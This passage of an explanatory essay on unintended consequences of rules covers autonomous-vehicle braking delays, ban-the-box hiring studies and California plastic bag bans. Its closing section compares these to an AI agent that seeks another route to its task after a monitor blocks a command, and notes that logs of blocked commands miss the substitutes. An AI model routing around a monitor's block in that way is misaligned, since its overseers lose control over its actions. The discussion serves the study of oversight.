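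Accident reports also leave out the harm that a rule prevents. If Uber's delay ever prevented a rear-end collision by stopping the car from braking hard for a plastic bag, there was no crash to investigate. Between September 2016 and March 2018, Uber's self-driving test cars had 37 other crashes and incidents, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The Board did not report how many of those 25 followed unnecessary braking, so they cannot show whether the delay was worthwhile.

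An invented example shows how much the answer depends on the missing numbers. Suppose the software detects 1,000 emergencies, of which 990 are false alarms, and one in 100 unnecessary hard stops leads to a minor rear-end collision. If the false alarms all clear within a second, the delay prevents about ten minor collisions, but it also delays braking in ten real emergencies. If that leads to even one death, most people would think the delay did more harm than good. If only one detection in 100,000 were real, the delay would prevent about 1,000 minor collisions for each real emergency, and the judgement would be harder.

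Even the basic record of an accident may be incomplete. Cruise's first reports to the federal road-safety regulator described the collision but not the dragging. The company later admitted to filing a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. Anyone relying on those reports would have counted a crash caused by a human driver but missed the additional injury caused by the taxi's own fallback.

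### Hiding criminal records from employers

Unlike accident reports, policy studies can measure average effects over thousands of decisions, but they seldom reveal why a particular person acted as they did. "Ban the box" laws in the United States are a well-studied example. They stop employers from asking about criminal records on job application forms, where applicants used to tick a box, but usually let them ask later. The laws mainly aim to help people with records find work. Supporters also hoped they would reduce racial gaps in employment, because Black men are more likely to have a record.

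The laws remove a piece of information but do not stop employers from rejecting applicants. An employer who still wants to avoid people with records may guess who has one. Economists call this *statistical discrimination*, which means judging individuals by the average of a group they belong to.

For example, a hypothetical employer receives applications from 100 people in group A, 10 of whom have a record, and 100 people in group B, 30 of whom do. It calls back anyone whose chance of having a record is below 20%.

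| Arrangement | Callbacks, group A | Callbacks, group B | Callbacks to people with records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer sees records | 90 | 70 | 0 |
| Records hidden, employer calls everyone with no visible record | 100 | 100 | 40 |
| Records hidden, employer guesses from the group | 100 | 0 | 10 |

The law works as intended if the employer keeps calling everyone with no visible record. If the employer adjusts to the law, 70 people in group B with clean records lose their callbacks. Unlike the delivery robot, which did badly because it failed to adjust to a block, this employer defeats part of the law's purpose by adjusting. It does so in pursuit of an aim that lawmakers do not share, which is the central problem in delegation theory.

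Amanda Agan and Sonja Starr tested for this in *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination* (2018). They sent about 15,000 online applications from fictitious young men to employers in New Jersey and New York City, before and after the laws took effect there. They randomly varied whether the applicant had a conviction and whether his name was distinctively Black or white. Among employers who asked about criminal records, applicants without a conviction were 63% more likely to get a callback.

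The law was meant to narrow the racial gap in callbacks, but it widened the gap at companies that had used the box. White applicants to these companies received 7% more callbacks than similar Black applicants before the law and 43% more after it. Agan and Starr think the best explanation is that employers relied on an exaggerated idea of how much conviction rates differ by race.

The random assignment makes this the strongest evidence that employers changed how they treated otherwise similar applicants. But the experiment measured callbacks rather than hiring, and it covered only two places and one kind of applicant. Jennifer Doleac and Benjamin Hansen studied employment itself in *The Unintended Consequences of "Ban the Box"* (2020). They used a national household survey to compare places that adopted the laws at different times. After adoption, the probability of being employed fell by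 3.4 percentage points, or 5.1%, for young Black men without a college degree.

Later work has made that second result less certain. In *Revisiting the Unintended Consequences of Ban the Box* (2024), Anne Burton and David Wasser corrected errors in the dates and coverage of the laws. The estimate from the original survey stayed about the same, but they found no statistically significant effect on employment in a much larger government survey. A larger sample should detect a real fall of this size more easily, though the disagreement does not show which survey is right.

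Other studies looked at the people or places the laws were meant to help. Evan Rose, in *Does Banning the Box Help Ex-Offenders Get Jobs?* (2021), used employment and conviction records to study a 2013 Seattle law and found that it had almost no effect on the jobs or earnings of people with convictions. Employers may have checked records later in hiring, or people with records may have been applying mostly to employers who did not mind. But Daniel Shoag and Stan Veuger, in *Ban-the-Box Measures Help High-Crime Neighborhoods* (2021), found that the laws raised employment among residents of high-crime neighbourhoods by up to 4%.

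These findings conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different groups. In the invented example, hiding the records gave callbacks to 10 people with records and took them from 70 people without records. A study of people with records would find a benefit, a study of group B would find harm, and a neighbourhood average could show either. There is good evidence of a wider racial gap in callbacks, but the evidence that the laws lowered employment among young Black men is now mixed.

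### Carrier bags and bin bags

For bans on plastic carrier bags, the substitute is easier to measure because shops record sales of bin bags. Many people reuse carrier bags as bin liners, so a ban may lead them to buy bin bags instead. Rebecca Taylor estimated this effect in *Bag Leakage* (2019). Cities and counties in California banned carrier bags at different times, which let her compare sales in places with and without a ban.

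The bans eliminated about 40 million pounds of plastic carrier bags, but purchases of bin bags rose by about 12 million pounds. Sales of small bin bags rose by 120%, medium ones by 64% and tall ones by 6%. Sales rose most for the bags closest in size to the banned ones, which is consistent with shoppers using them as replacements.

The substitute offset 12 million of the 40 million pounds of plastic saved, or 30%. This is a *partial offset* because total plastic use still fell by 28 million pounds. A *reversal* would require an offset above 100%. Counting only the banned bags would correctly show a reduction but overstate it by about 43%, since 40 is 43% more than 28.

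Taylor also estimated that shoppers had been reusing 12% to 22% of carrier bags as bin liners. The offset by weight is larger because bin bags are heavier. If shoppers replaced each reused bag with one bin bag, a bin bag must have weighed about 1.4 to 2.5 times as much as a carrier bag.

Whether 30% is a good measure of the offset depends on the harm in question. Weight is a reasonable measure if the aim is to use less plastic. If the aim is to keep bags out of rivers and trees, the offset is probably smaller, because people usually put bin bags out for collection. The extra bin bags would cancel the whole benefit only if each pound of them did more than 3.3 times as much harm as a pound of carrier bags. Neither calculation includes the paper and reusable bags that shoppers switched to, which take energy and water to make, so the overall effect could be worse than the figure for plastic suggests.

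### How far employers and shoppers resemble AI systems

Shoppers with no carrier bags still need to line their bins, and employers who cannot see criminal records may still want to avoid hiring people who have them. In both cases, the rule removed one way to meet a goal without changing the goal. An AI agent that looks for another way to finish its task after a monitor blocks a command is similar. The filtered drones and robot arms differ because their policies stayed fixed and did not search for alternatives.

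Because ban-the-box laws hide information, they resemble deleting a sensitive field from the data that an automated hiring system uses. If developers retrain the system to predict the same outcome, it will tend to give more weight to whatever correlates with the missing field, which could include a name or an address. If they delete the field without retraining, the result depends on how the system handles a blank. It might treat every applicant as having no record, or as suspect.

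The size of an effect on people is a poor guide to its size in an AI system. The average offset among shoppers was well below 100% because shoppers differ from one another and most carrier bags were never reused. Thousands of copies of one AI model share a policy and may respond to a block in much the same way, so their offset could be close to zero or close to total. Shoppers also have to pay for bin bags, which discourages some, whereas a software agent can often try another command with almost no effort.

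Employers have reasons for restraint that an AI agent may lack, including anti-discrimination law and their reputation. But developers can retrain a model or give it a different objective, whereas lawmakers cannot change what employers want. Developers can also record a model's actions in far more detail than any shop records its sales. Taylor could calculate the offset only because her data covered bin bags as well as the banned bags. A developer who logs only blocked commands could count the actions prevented, as Taylor counted the 40 million pounds of banned bags, but not the actions that might have replaced them.
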